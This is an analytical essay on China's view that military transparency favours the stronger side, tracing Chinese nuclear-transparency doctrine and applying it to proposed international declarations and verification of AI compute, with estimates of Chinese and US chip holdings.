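# China's view that transparency favours the stronger side, and what it implies for declaring AI compute

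## AI compute, declarations and the gap between China and the United States

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and also the amount of calculation those chips can do. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would declare their compute to one another, much as nuclear powers have declared missiles. Such an agreement would achieve little without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

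Chinese officials and arms-control scholars have long argued that openness about military capabilities favours the stronger side, because a strong state loses little by revealing its forces, while a weak state that does so helps its enemy target them. China has applied this view to its nuclear forces, whose numbers and locations it keeps secret. The argument depends on a distinction between transparency of intentions, or openness about policy and purposes (such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first), and transparency of capabilities, or openness about numbers, types, locations and performance. Deliberately withholding information about capabilities is called opacity.

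China is the weaker side in AI compute, with far less than the United States. It might therefore refuse to declare what it has, or it might trade openness for concessions. Most of the reasoning that applies China's view of nuclear transparency to AI chips is inference by analysts, and Chinese sources on nuclear transparency are not enough to settle the question.

### Why agreements would start from chips

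AI chips can be counted, unlike software, which can be copied in seconds. They are physical objects that need buildings, cooling and a great deal of power, and very few firms can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following the chips through their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They think a covert data centre may be hard to detect, and they expect developers to become better at spreading one training run over many sites, so that inspecting any single building reveals less.

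*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the few companies on which the AI chip supply chain depends. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the logic, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. This description fits China less well than it once did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expects the newest chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to depend much more heavily on the Chinese foundry SMIC, and probably on memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. A monitor who counted only the chips leaving TSMC would miss those made at SMIC, so a declaration by China would matter more than the narrow supply chain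 suggests.

Even without declarations, researchers can partly account for the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. The chips' locations are harder to establish than their owners. The data centres Epoch had identified housed only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large ones.

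### What a compute declaration contains

A compute declaration is a state's formal report, to another state or an international body, of the AI compute it holds, where that compute is, or what its owners do with it. Verification means checking that the declaration is true and complete, by inspection, technical means or intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations and five included reporting of compute use. In their account, states would declare most existing chips when they join such an agreement, and inspectors would then search for any that remained hidden.

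A declaration of AI compute would cover chips, sites and uses. For chips, a state would list their number, type and owners. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that others own the vast majority of the chips used by the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese companies rent capacity abroad. A treaty would therefore have to settle whether a state declares the chips its companies own, the chips on its territory or the chips its companies use, and for China those totals differ a good deal.

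For each site, a declaration would give the address and the electrical power the site can draw, which limits how many chips can run there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows what an entry might look like, using outside evidence about Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. From satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment, Epoch estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an American chip that first shipped in 2022. Its analysts date the opening of individual buildings partly by the blur of turning fans on the cooling towers, but the images don't show what Huawei computes inside.

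The last layer, uses, covers which large training runs or deployments ran on which chips, and for how long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the verifier must confirm both that declared uses are what the state claims and that there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires an account of all activity in known data centres and some assurance that no hidden data centres exist.

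A list of uses is of little value unless the state also declares the chips and sites behind it. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in thirty days. If the jobs in its log, once checked, add up to nearly that number, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. But it can't rule out a forbidden run if the state keeps another 10,000 chips somewhere else.

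Every added layer also increases exposure, which is the information an adversary gains from a declaration or inspection, beyond whether the declaring state is complying, and can use against that state. Monitoring strong enough to prove compliance may reveal enough to endanger the state being monitored. This problem is known as the transparency-security tradeoff, and Baker and colleagues look to confidentiality-preserving technology to ease it.

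### How far China trails

Epoch compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The newest estimate of national shares, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records. It finds that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Other estimates differ mostly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned around a quarter. That count excludes capacity rented abroad and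 smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

All of these estimates have wide margins of error. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on AI computing clusters up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, partly because they covered only verified systems and partly because China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. Still, only very large errors could reverse the ranking.

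The gap between single sites looks wider. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Larger Chinese projects are planned. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that the Chinese company Envision opened in August with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. That figure measures electrical power, however, and is a poor guide to how many chips will be installed.

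The gap in new production is wider than the gap in existing stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is far less powerful, these totals equal 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei. Other firms in both countries also make AI chips, so this ratio is a proxy for the national one.

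### Short of chips, not of electricity

US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. As a result, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently a tighter constraint. Huawei has been using foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and with Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

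Imports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Both governments have obstructed such sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and that Beijing has told domestic technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025 and missed its target. According to Yang (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*, the company's president told investors that Tencent had wanted to buy chips but for a long time could not get them.

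*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) assesses each layer of the AI industry and rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors but China ahead in energy. A China Mobile manager cited in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* says data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan (roughly five US cents) per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or in the Yangtze River Delta. One project in Inner Mongolia sends wind and solar power to a computing cluster over its own line, bypassing the public grid.

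Cheap power makes it easier for China to use weaker chips. Horinger's 170 megawatts work out at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten put the figure for Nvidia hardware at about one kilowatt. China can afford the extra power, but power cannot make up for chips that it can neither make nor buy.

### Why the official totals do not settle it

China does publish national totals. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing capacity", the official category for AI, at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

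The ministry's total is hard to interpret because the announcement, as reported, does not specify how many bits each "calculation" uses. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, and an H100 performs about two million billion 8-bit operations a second but only half as many at 16 bits. The total equals about 1.1 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations and about 2.2 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. Earlier official figures used a third format. The national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 was in 32-bit operations, according to Hanso (2025) in *More Than Meets the AI*.

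Chinese counts also differ from one another. The National Data Administration, the central government's data agency, gave the equivalent of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A forecast by the market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for the same year. If the official figure is for 16-bit computing, it would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the roughly two million implied by Epoch's smuggling estimate. But the agency and Epoch may have counted different chips, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

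Estimates of each country's share raise the same problem. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a 2026 conference that China has 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). His figure for China is twice Epoch's. It may include ordinary servers as well as AI chips, which would explain much of the difference between the two estimates, but Global Times does not define "computing capacity".

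### The national computing power network

The Chinese state knows more about this compute than any foreign analyst, partly because of the national computing power network, a state-led programme to connect data centres across the country and schedule their capacity jointly. Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, describes it in the newspaper feature *织就算力一张网* (2026) as a high-speed network that links scattered data centres, supercomputing centres and AI centres so that customers can draw on them as needed, much as they draw electricity. Central ministries set the plans, city authorities run local platforms, and companies operate the nodes, such as the one in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards. The government plan *算力互联互通行动计划* calls for national, regional and industry platforms by 2026 and for standard connections among most of the country's public compute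 by 2028. Suppliers that join Shanghai's platform must report the type and scale of their compute, under the Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026). Global Times, citing the National Data Administration, reports that a national trial platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule 110 EFLOPS, which is about 7 per cent of the official AI total for the end of 2025. The state can thus see much more compute than it can direct. Its records are probably incomplete, since the government plan's targets concern public compute and may not cover the clusters that companies or the armed forces keep for themselves. Beijing could presumably use these records to fill in the chips and sites of a declaration, although Chinese officials have not proposed this.

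## What Chinese officials and scholars say about transparency

The records behind the national computing power network would probably let Beijing declare much of its compute. The closest evidence on whether it would agree to do so is what Chinese officials and scholars say about revealing weapons, though their arguments concern missiles, warheads and warships, not AI chips. No single text sets out the doctrine, but they have repeated the same few arguments for more than thirty years in speeches, interviews, UN working papers and short passages of longer reports.

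### The official line since 1991

Wu Riqiang, an arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University, traced the government's position in a 2016 chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. The earliest statement he identifies is a working paper China submitted to the UN Disarmament Commission in 1991. In it, China argued that states reveal military information to make the world safer, so no state should become less safe by doing so. It also argued that all states should agree on transparency measures together, voluntarily and as equals.

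In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, who sat on the Standing Committee of China's legislature, proposed eight principles for transparency in armaments at a conference of parliamentarians in New Delhi. He said transparency should aim at peace and stability and respect "undiminished security for all", the principle that an arms-control measure must leave no state less secure. It needs a suitable international environment, and states should agree on feasible measures through equal negotiation. Nobody should demand the same measures from every country, and bilateral, regional and unilateral steps should accompany those of the UN. His two more pointed principles were that states with the largest and most advanced arsenals are obliged to disclose their arms and deployments first, and that transparency in armaments must not harm any country's peaceful development of civilian technology. Although Peng did not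 have AI chips in mind, a Chinese negotiator could cite the principle on civilian technology against a compute register that covered commercial data centres.

Chinese diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva offered a shorter list of four principles in 2008 and 2009. They said that appropriate and feasible measures can build trust but must respect undiminished security, and that each state should decide for itself which to adopt. They also said that transparency is only one kind of confidence-building measure and does not necessarily bring security. As Wu summarises them, the four principles no longer include the obligation on the best-armed states to go first.

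Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the defence ministry's foreign affairs office, told the press in October 2009 that openness about strategic intentions matters most and that China already offered a great deal of it. He said transparency also depends on mutual trust, which the United States was damaging by selling weapons to Taiwan and sending reconnaissance ships and aircraft along China's coast. He added that the Chinese military was opening up all the same. China's report to the 2010 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) contained the familiar elements: undiminished security, voluntary measures and a claim that China's nuclear policy was already open. The 2015 report kept essentially the same wording.

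Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, divided nuclear transparency into doctrine and numbers in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, according to the ministry's official transcript, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). On doctrine, he called China the most transparent of the nuclear powers because it pledges unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first. On numbers, he defended keeping adversaries unsure how many weapons a country has, which specialists call quantitative ambiguity. He would not confirm any American estimate of China's arsenal or say whether it was larger than Britain's or France's.

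Fu linked China's secrecy to its pledge never to strike first. A state that makes that pledge needs weapons that will survive someone else's first strike, and he called China's force "extremely limited". He listed the threats to it: an American arsenal of up to 6,000 warheads, Washington's refusal to rule out first use, its missile defences, and its talk of placing intermediate-range missiles near China. Under these circumstances, he said, "you can't expect China to be both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers." By this reasoning, the case for secrecy would weaken if the circumstances improved. Fu said China would be happy to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms talks if Washington cut its arsenal to a level comparable to China's, though he doubted this would happen in his lifetime.

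The government's latest white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), takes the same position. It says nuclear transparency should serve mutual trust, take account of each country's security and remain voluntary. It considers openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind in current conditions, and presents the no-first-use pledge as "the most practical measure of transparency". The government is more open about its military spending, which it has reported to the UN every year since 2007.

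Five months later, China's foreign ministry went further. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), its report to this year's NPT review conference, the ministry warns that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability" and adds that disclosing some states' sensitive information harms non-proliferation and nuclear security. The 2010 report, as Wu quotes it, defended secrecy on the grounds of each state's own safety, whereas the 2026 report presents it as a benefit to everyone. The ministry does not explain how disclosure would cause this wider harm.

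The same report's passage on verification may matter more for compute. The ministry accepts that effective verification makes compliance with disarmament treaties more credible, but it opposes verification measures that states develop apart from a specific treaty, and it rejects any universal template. If Beijing took the same view of AI, it would object more to a stand-alone scheme for declaring chips than to a declaration under a treaty it had helped negotiate.

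None of these official statements says outright that transparency favours the strong. They refer to undiminished security and national conditions, and the 2026 report says only that differences in forces and policies lead to "different levels and focuses of transparency". Scholars and the state media make the claim more bluntly, but several of those scholars work for the armed forces, so the scholars and officials are closely connected.

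### Who gains from disclosure

Lu Yin, a researcher at the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), said in 2009 that "transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence." *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon, 2010) quotes her as adding that stronger countries use it to put pressure on weak ones, or even to bully them. A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies argued in the magazine Beijing Review that weak countries become more vulnerable when they expose their limited military resources.

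According to Wu's Carnegie Endowment chapter, Chinese scholars often tell American counterparts in nuclear dialogues that transparency favours the stronger side. They say the US arsenal is so large that the United States could publish its exact number of warheads without weakening its deterrent. If China published the number and locations of its weapons, they argue, its force would become less survivable, meaning less able to retain usable weapons after an enemy's first strike.

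The *Beijing Review* article illustrates the value of opacity with a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang, the chief minister of a small kingdom, faces a formidable enemy with only an empty fortress, and defeats the enemy by making it suspect an ambush. The story is an awkward example because Zhuge Liang is saved by an enemy that overestimates his strength, while the scholars in the nuclear dialogues need only an enemy that cannot find every weapon. Unlike a bluffing state, which has to hide how little it has, a state protecting real weapons may be able to reveal roughly how many it has and still keep them safe.

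If disclosure helps the strong and hurts the weak, a single standard for both is unfair, and the strong should disclose more and sooner. Peng made this an official demand in 1993. Among scholars, Teng Jianqun states the argument most plainly. In a 2009 article that Wu quotes, he wrote that strong and weak countries "cannot possibly be lined up and measured according to the same standard". Shen Dingli, an arms-control expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said an American request for nuclear disclosure made no sense because the two countries' nuclear strength was so unequal, according to *U.S. Makes an Irrational Request*, Watching America's translation of a Chinese news report.

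The United States, as the strongest state, did disclose first. In May 2010 it announced that it had held 5,113 nuclear weapons in September 2009, 84 per cent fewer than in 1967, and released details of how its stockpile had changed since 1962. *Transparency Conceals Fear* (Teng 2010) reported that many analysts saw the announcement as an attempt to pressure China and others to follow. China did not publish a number in response, and a decade later Fu still refused to confirm one. So in the Chinese view, disclosure by the stronger side does not oblige the weaker side to respond in kind. If Washington declared its AI compute first, it would meet Peng's demand, but this precedent suggests it could not count on China to do the same.

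### Intentions before capabilities

Most Chinese scholars agree with Qian and Fu that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. Wu's Carnegie Endowment chapter explains their reasoning with the example that the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not Britain's, because only North Korea is hostile. Between friendly states, Wu argues, the number of weapons is unimportant. An article in Beijing Review goes as far as to say that China's no-first-use pledge makes questions about the number and deployment of its bombs of little importance.

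The American scholar Brendan Mulvaney gave the standard Western reply in a Chinese journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, in 2005. He argued that a country's armed forces can hardly change dramatically in a short time, whereas its intentions can change very quickly and may be deceptive. A government that plans its defences around another's promises could be unprepared.

Wu Xiaoming and Xu Weidi answered him in the same journal that year. They argued that how much a state stresses intentions or capabilities depends on its strength and on which intentions it wants to show. This defence is candid because it attributes China's preference for intentions partly to weakness. It also implies that the preference could change as China grows stronger.

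China's record since then does not fully support either side's argument. Its no-first-use pledge has stood since 1964, which is some evidence that declared intentions can last. In 2020 Fu said that China would keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level required for national security and saw no need to enlarge them much, and the government repeated the wording about the minimum level in its 2025 white paper. But outside estimates of the arsenal rose steeply between the two statements. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, gives figures of around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. Mulvaney expected policy to change faster than forces, but China's estimated arsenal more than doubled while its stated policy stayed the same.

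The weakness in the Chinese case is that the declared intentions cover too little. Wu observed in his Carnegie Endowment chapter that China is the most open of all countries about the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, but says almost nothing about how it plans to develop them or what determines the size of its arsenal. "The minimum level" could mean 200 warheads or 1,000. A Chinese statement of peaceful purposes for AI would leave the same gap unless it also indicated roughly how much compute those purposes require.

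### Trust before transparency

Zhou Bo, a fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, compares disclosure to a confession, which people are unlikely to make to a possible enemy. Zhou (2013) argues in *Understanding China's Military Transparency* that openness comes only from trust, and that Western countries that want more openness must first convince China that they mean no harm.

Chen Zhou, who edited a book on military transparency for the PLA's publishing house, differs slightly from Zhou Bo, who believes openness can only follow trust. Chen calls transparency one means of building trust between armed forces, along with respect for each other's core interests. The difference could matter in a negotiation, because Zhou Bo's view rules out even a small early disclosure, while Chen's allows a limited one as one of several trust-building steps. But Chen also warns that, without a breakthrough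 in trust, Western countries would keep accusing China however much it revealed.

American officials tend to put transparency before trust, the reverse of the Chinese order. Economy, in *China's Growing Transparency*, reports their view that trust and cooperation are hard to build without transparency. Each side therefore asks the other to move first. Chen Dingding's *Military Transparency Is Overrated* (The Diplomat, 2014) lists the reasons Chinese scholars give for China's limited openness, starting with the need for trust. Chen himself thinks that only mutual strategic restraint can keep China and the United States from conflict.

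In his Carnegie Endowment chapter, Wu attributes the disagreement partly to philosophy. He argues that Chinese thinkers look at the whole and try to settle the strategic question first, expecting the details to follow, while Western thinkers start with practical steps and hope they add up. He admits that the Chinese approach may produce no progress while the strategic question remains unsettled.

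History gives some reason to doubt that trust must come before transparency. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet they exchanged the numbers of their nuclear weapons and the coordinates of their bases. Zhou Bo attributes their arms reduction talks to strategic equilibrium, because each side had more than enough warheads and could safely give some up. He says China has no such equilibrium with the United States. If he is right, China's weakness is the real obstacle to transparency, and a more equal balance would achieve much of what Chinese officials expect from trust. But the balance of forces does not easily explain China's earlier openness. Wu points out that China let American visitors into almost all of its nuclear weapons research facilities in the 1980s and 1990s, when relations were good and its arsenal was far weaker than America's.

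### The "dilemma of transparency"

Some Chinese scholars doubt that Washington requests openness to get information. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng argued in 2014 that American policy aims to create a "dilemma of transparency" for rivals. As Wu summarises their argument in his Carnegie Endowment chapter, one country demands that a rival reveal its forces. The rival becomes suspicious and resists, which makes the first country more suspicious, and neither can break the cycle. Xu and Han say that the United States gains most when the rival refuses, because it can then damage the rival's reputation, justify what they call coercive transparency measures and do more to contain the rival.

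Wu mentions that American ships and aircraft collect intelligence close to China's coast, and that Washington justifies this partly by China's lack of transparency. He thinks the real purpose is to learn things that no country, including the United States, would disclose, such as the signals of its radars and the sounds of its submarines. More openness from Beijing would therefore not end the missions.

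Complying with calls for transparency brings China little reward, according to Guo Rui, who studied how the mainstream Western media reported on Chinese defence transparency. He found that their recognition of China's openness rose with how friendly relations were between China and the outlets' home countries, not with improvements in China's transparency.

Officials have voiced a similar suspicion. In the Kommersant interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Fu called Washington's proposal for three-way nuclear talks with Russia and China "a ploy to create a pretext" for leaving New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their strategic weapons.

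The theory is difficult to test, because a country that sincerely wanted information would also make demands and criticise a refusal. The American disclosure of 2010 is consistent with both a real commitment to openness and an attempt to embarrass China. If the theory is right, public pressure should fail, and the record supports that. Wu writes that the Trump administration's attempt to shame China into negotiations in 2020 failed, and that coercion only reinforces Beijing's belief that arms control is a political tool. No Chinese source here extends this reasoning to AI, but Beijing might likewise see a public demand to declare its compute as a trap, particularly if Washington seemed ready to use a refusal to justify tighter chip controls.

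### The lesson of the test bans

Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, traces these attitudes to an arms-control tradition that China developed in its early nuclear diplomacy, when it was the weaker party. In this tradition, China puts defence modernisation first, favours building forces over reassuring others, and maintains a high level of secrecy.

China's leaders decided to seek nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. While Chinese scientists were still working on the bomb, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried and failed to bring China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which would have kept it from developing one. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, its government called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to consolidate the three countries' nuclear monopoly (Rust, 2025, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal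 a New Era of Arms Control?*).

Further American and Soviet proposals to limit testing confirmed the lesson for Beijing. Wu explains that Beijing believed the superpowers would carry out all the tests they needed and then write treaties that restricted everyone else. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 fitted this pattern, since the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45. Wu argues that by freezing this difference, the treaty held China's programme at a low technical level, especially in warhead reliability and the design of new warheads.

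This grievance is separate from the fear of exposure. Beijing objected to the test bans because it believed they fixed the ranking of the nuclear powers while China was behind. The parallel worry about compute would be that a register of chips is the first step towards a cap, and that the country proposing it already has about seven times China's share of compute. Confidential inspections and limits on what inspectors see would not address that worry. Wu writes only about nuclear weapons, so the parallel is an inference, but it suggests that Beijing would want to know what a declaration was leading to before discussing its contents.

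China still signed the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty despite the gap in testing. It had not ratified the treaty by 2020, but Fu said it was keeping to its moratorium on tests and sending data to the treaty's monitoring system.

The tradition that Wu describes is still visible in official texts. An analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) finds its influence in the 2025 white paper, which repeats, for instance, that nuclear threats and blackmail compelled China to build the bomb.

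### Chinese critics of secrecy

A few Chinese experts accept most of the official reasoning but still think China hides too much. Wu's Carnegie Endowment chapter describes several of them. Yang Chengjun wrote in 2007 that excessive secrecy reflects a lack of confidence. He thought developing countries feel so exposed to Western intelligence gathering that they confuse normal military exchanges with military secrets. He recommended academic exchanges, visits by senior officers, hotlines and joint exercises.

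Fan Jishe argued in 2010 that China should respond to American pressure by gradually becoming more open about its nuclear forces. He proposed a white paper on nuclear policy that would explain why China shows restraint, why others should believe its commitments, and which outside events might change its plans. Naming those events would reveal some of the intentions China has not declared.

Wu himself went further, proposing that Beijing publish an upper limit for its warheads, which he then put at 300 or 500, name all its nuclear weapons and announce most of its strategic missile tests. He also noted that China's opacity had led some foreign scholars to believe in a larger arsenal and to oppose cuts in their own countries' forces. A research team at Georgetown University had suggested that China might have 3,000 nuclear weapons, and a Russian expert estimated 1,600 to 1,800. Wu considered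 such figures baseless.

These critics disagree with the government about how much China can safely reveal, but none proposes that it publish its exact number of warheads or their locations. Most of their suggestions concern policy, personal contact or rough limits. In a similar debate about compute, people might support publishing national totals or safety policies well before anyone suggested listing sites.

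Wu also attributes some of the secrecy to habit. China once classified everything related to the military, which he thinks was reasonable when the country faced serious threats. Many of the rules remained after they were no longer needed. The address of the missile force's headquarters was not on any map, although foreign leaders had visited it several times. The defence ministry had never released the annual disclosure report that government bodies must publish under a 2008 regulation. Foreign concessions might address a strategic reason for secrecy, but they would do little to stop officials from classifying information by default.

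China's argument is most vulnerable on whether the country will become more open as it grows stronger. Kardon pointed out in 2010 that if transparency favours the strong, a country should find it more attractive as it gains strength. He found signs of this in better-publicised missile tests and naval exercises, and in a *Global Times* editorial headed "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Zhou makes the same prediction from the Chinese side, saying that China will become more transparent as it grows more confident in its strength and in others' good intentions. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, a study written for Chinese readers, Wu concludes from the American-Soviet talks that openness about military modernisation builds confidence and helps to avoid miscalculation.

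So far the change has been selective. Kardon noted that the PLA preferred parades and scripted exercises to substantial disclosure, which is still a fair description. In the 2026 NPT report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts the September 2025 military parade among China's transparency measures. It names five nuclear-capable missiles displayed there but gives no numbers for any of them.

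## How secrecy protects a small nuclear force, and when it stops helping

The claim that disclosure endangers the weaker side is easiest to defend for a small nuclear force. A much stronger enemy might hope to destroy such a force in one surprise attack, and is deterred largely by doubt that it would destroy every weapon. But China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads, and keeping the total secret protects a large force much less than a small one.

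### What an attacker needs to know

To escape retaliation altogether, an attacker must find and destroy every enemy weapon, and know that it has found them all. Satellites help find weapons and accurate warheads help destroy them, but neither can prove that none was missed. An official total from the other side could provide that proof. If American intelligence had found 20 Chinese launchers and Beijing announced that it had 20, the Americans would know they had found every one, and if Beijing announced 25, they would know to look for five more.

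Disclosing the number of weapons in a small nuclear force can weaken its protection even if their locations stay secret. This is the argument for the quantitative ambiguity that Fu Cong defended. Geographical ambiguity, which means keeping an adversary unsure where the weapons are, protects the force more directly, because an attacker can't aim at a missile it hasn't found.

An attacker also needs many weapons to destroy those on the list. Li Bin, a physicist and arms-control expert at Tsinghua University, explains in his introduction to the Carnegie Endowment volume that one nuclear weapon can destroy at most one of the enemy's, and in practice it may take several. (He seems to assume that the enemy bases its weapons apart, since one strike on a storage site could destroy many.) An attacker therefore needs precise locations and a much larger arsenal than its victim. Li says the United States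 has never given up on "damage limitation", which means destroying enough of a rival's weapons to make its retaliation bearable, but can't fully achieve it.

In the same volume, Wu Riqiang argued that China's ability to retaliate was uncertain rather than assured, because its arsenal was small, its land-based missiles were usually not on alert, and it could not build quiet nuclear submarines. An enemy's first strike might conceivably have destroyed the whole arsenal, so deterrence depended on the enemy being unable to count on that. Wu thought China had to preserve and increase the enemy's doubt.

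Wu wanted China to keep only some facts about its nuclear arsenal secret. He thought that revealing the exact number of weapons and where China stores and deploys them would be harmful, because it could help an enemy plan a disarming strike. The missiles' precise range and accuracy would help an enemy plan for war, and details of their trajectories and guidance would help it design countermeasures. But he saw no danger in giving the arsenal's rough size, which he estimated at no more than 300 weapons at the time. He also wanted Beijing to announce missile names and tests, which he thought would strengthen deterrence by showing rivals that China could hit back.

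### Why other nuclear powers could say more

Wu contrasts China with two other kinds of nuclear force. The United States and Russia rely on very large, roughly equal arsenals. They exchanged weapon numbers and base coordinates, allowed inspections, and left their missile bases uncamouflaged so that satellites could easily identify them.

Britain and France are a better comparison, because their arsenals are smaller than China's. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, lists about 290 warheads for France and a ceiling of 260 for Britain. Each country keeps at least one quiet submarine on patrol at all times. An enemy could know exactly how many missiles the submarine carries and still not find it. Wu therefore reasons that publishing the number of missiles does not weaken either deterrent, because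 both depend on geographical ambiguity and do not need quantitative ambiguity.

Even so, the open states have become less open. The United States refused to declassify the size of its stockpile in 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 Britain said it would stop publishing figures for its operational warheads and missiles. SIPRI complained that year that such decisions make it politically easier for other nuclear powers to refuse to disclose. American and Russian declarations under New START ended when the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Britain's submarines did not become easier to find in 2021, so Wu's mechanism can't explain why Britain changed its policy. A government with a survivable force can be open at an acceptable risk, but it may still prefer secrecy.

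### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a small force can gain by keeping its total number of launchers secret. Suppose an attacker has located 20 launchers and has a 0.95 probability of destroying each one, independent of the other strikes.

If the attacker knows that there are only 20 launchers and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If it instead thinks the total is equally likely to be 20 or 25, and it has not located the extra five, the chance of complete success halves to about 18 per cent, because the extra five would survive if they exist.

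If an attacker has located all 600 separate targets in a larger force and fires one warhead at each, about 30 still survive on average, and the chance that none survives is practically zero. Confirming that the total is 600 helps the attacker very little, because it already expects some to survive.

The attacker could also fire two warheads at every target. If those strikes are independent too, each target's chance of survival drops from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

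| The force, as the attacker sees it | Chance that none survives, one warhead per target | Chance that none survives, two warheads per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers, all located, total known | 36% | 95% |
| 20 located, total equally likely to be 20 or 25 | 18% | 48% |
| 600 targets, all located, total known | Almost zero | 22% |

The second column strengthens the small force's case for secrecy, because its hidden launchers are almost its only protection against being disarmed by an attacker with plenty of accurate warheads. The large force is less safe than it first looked, but the attacker must use 1,200 warheads and know every location to get a 22 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. A large force can therefore disclose its total more safely than its locations.

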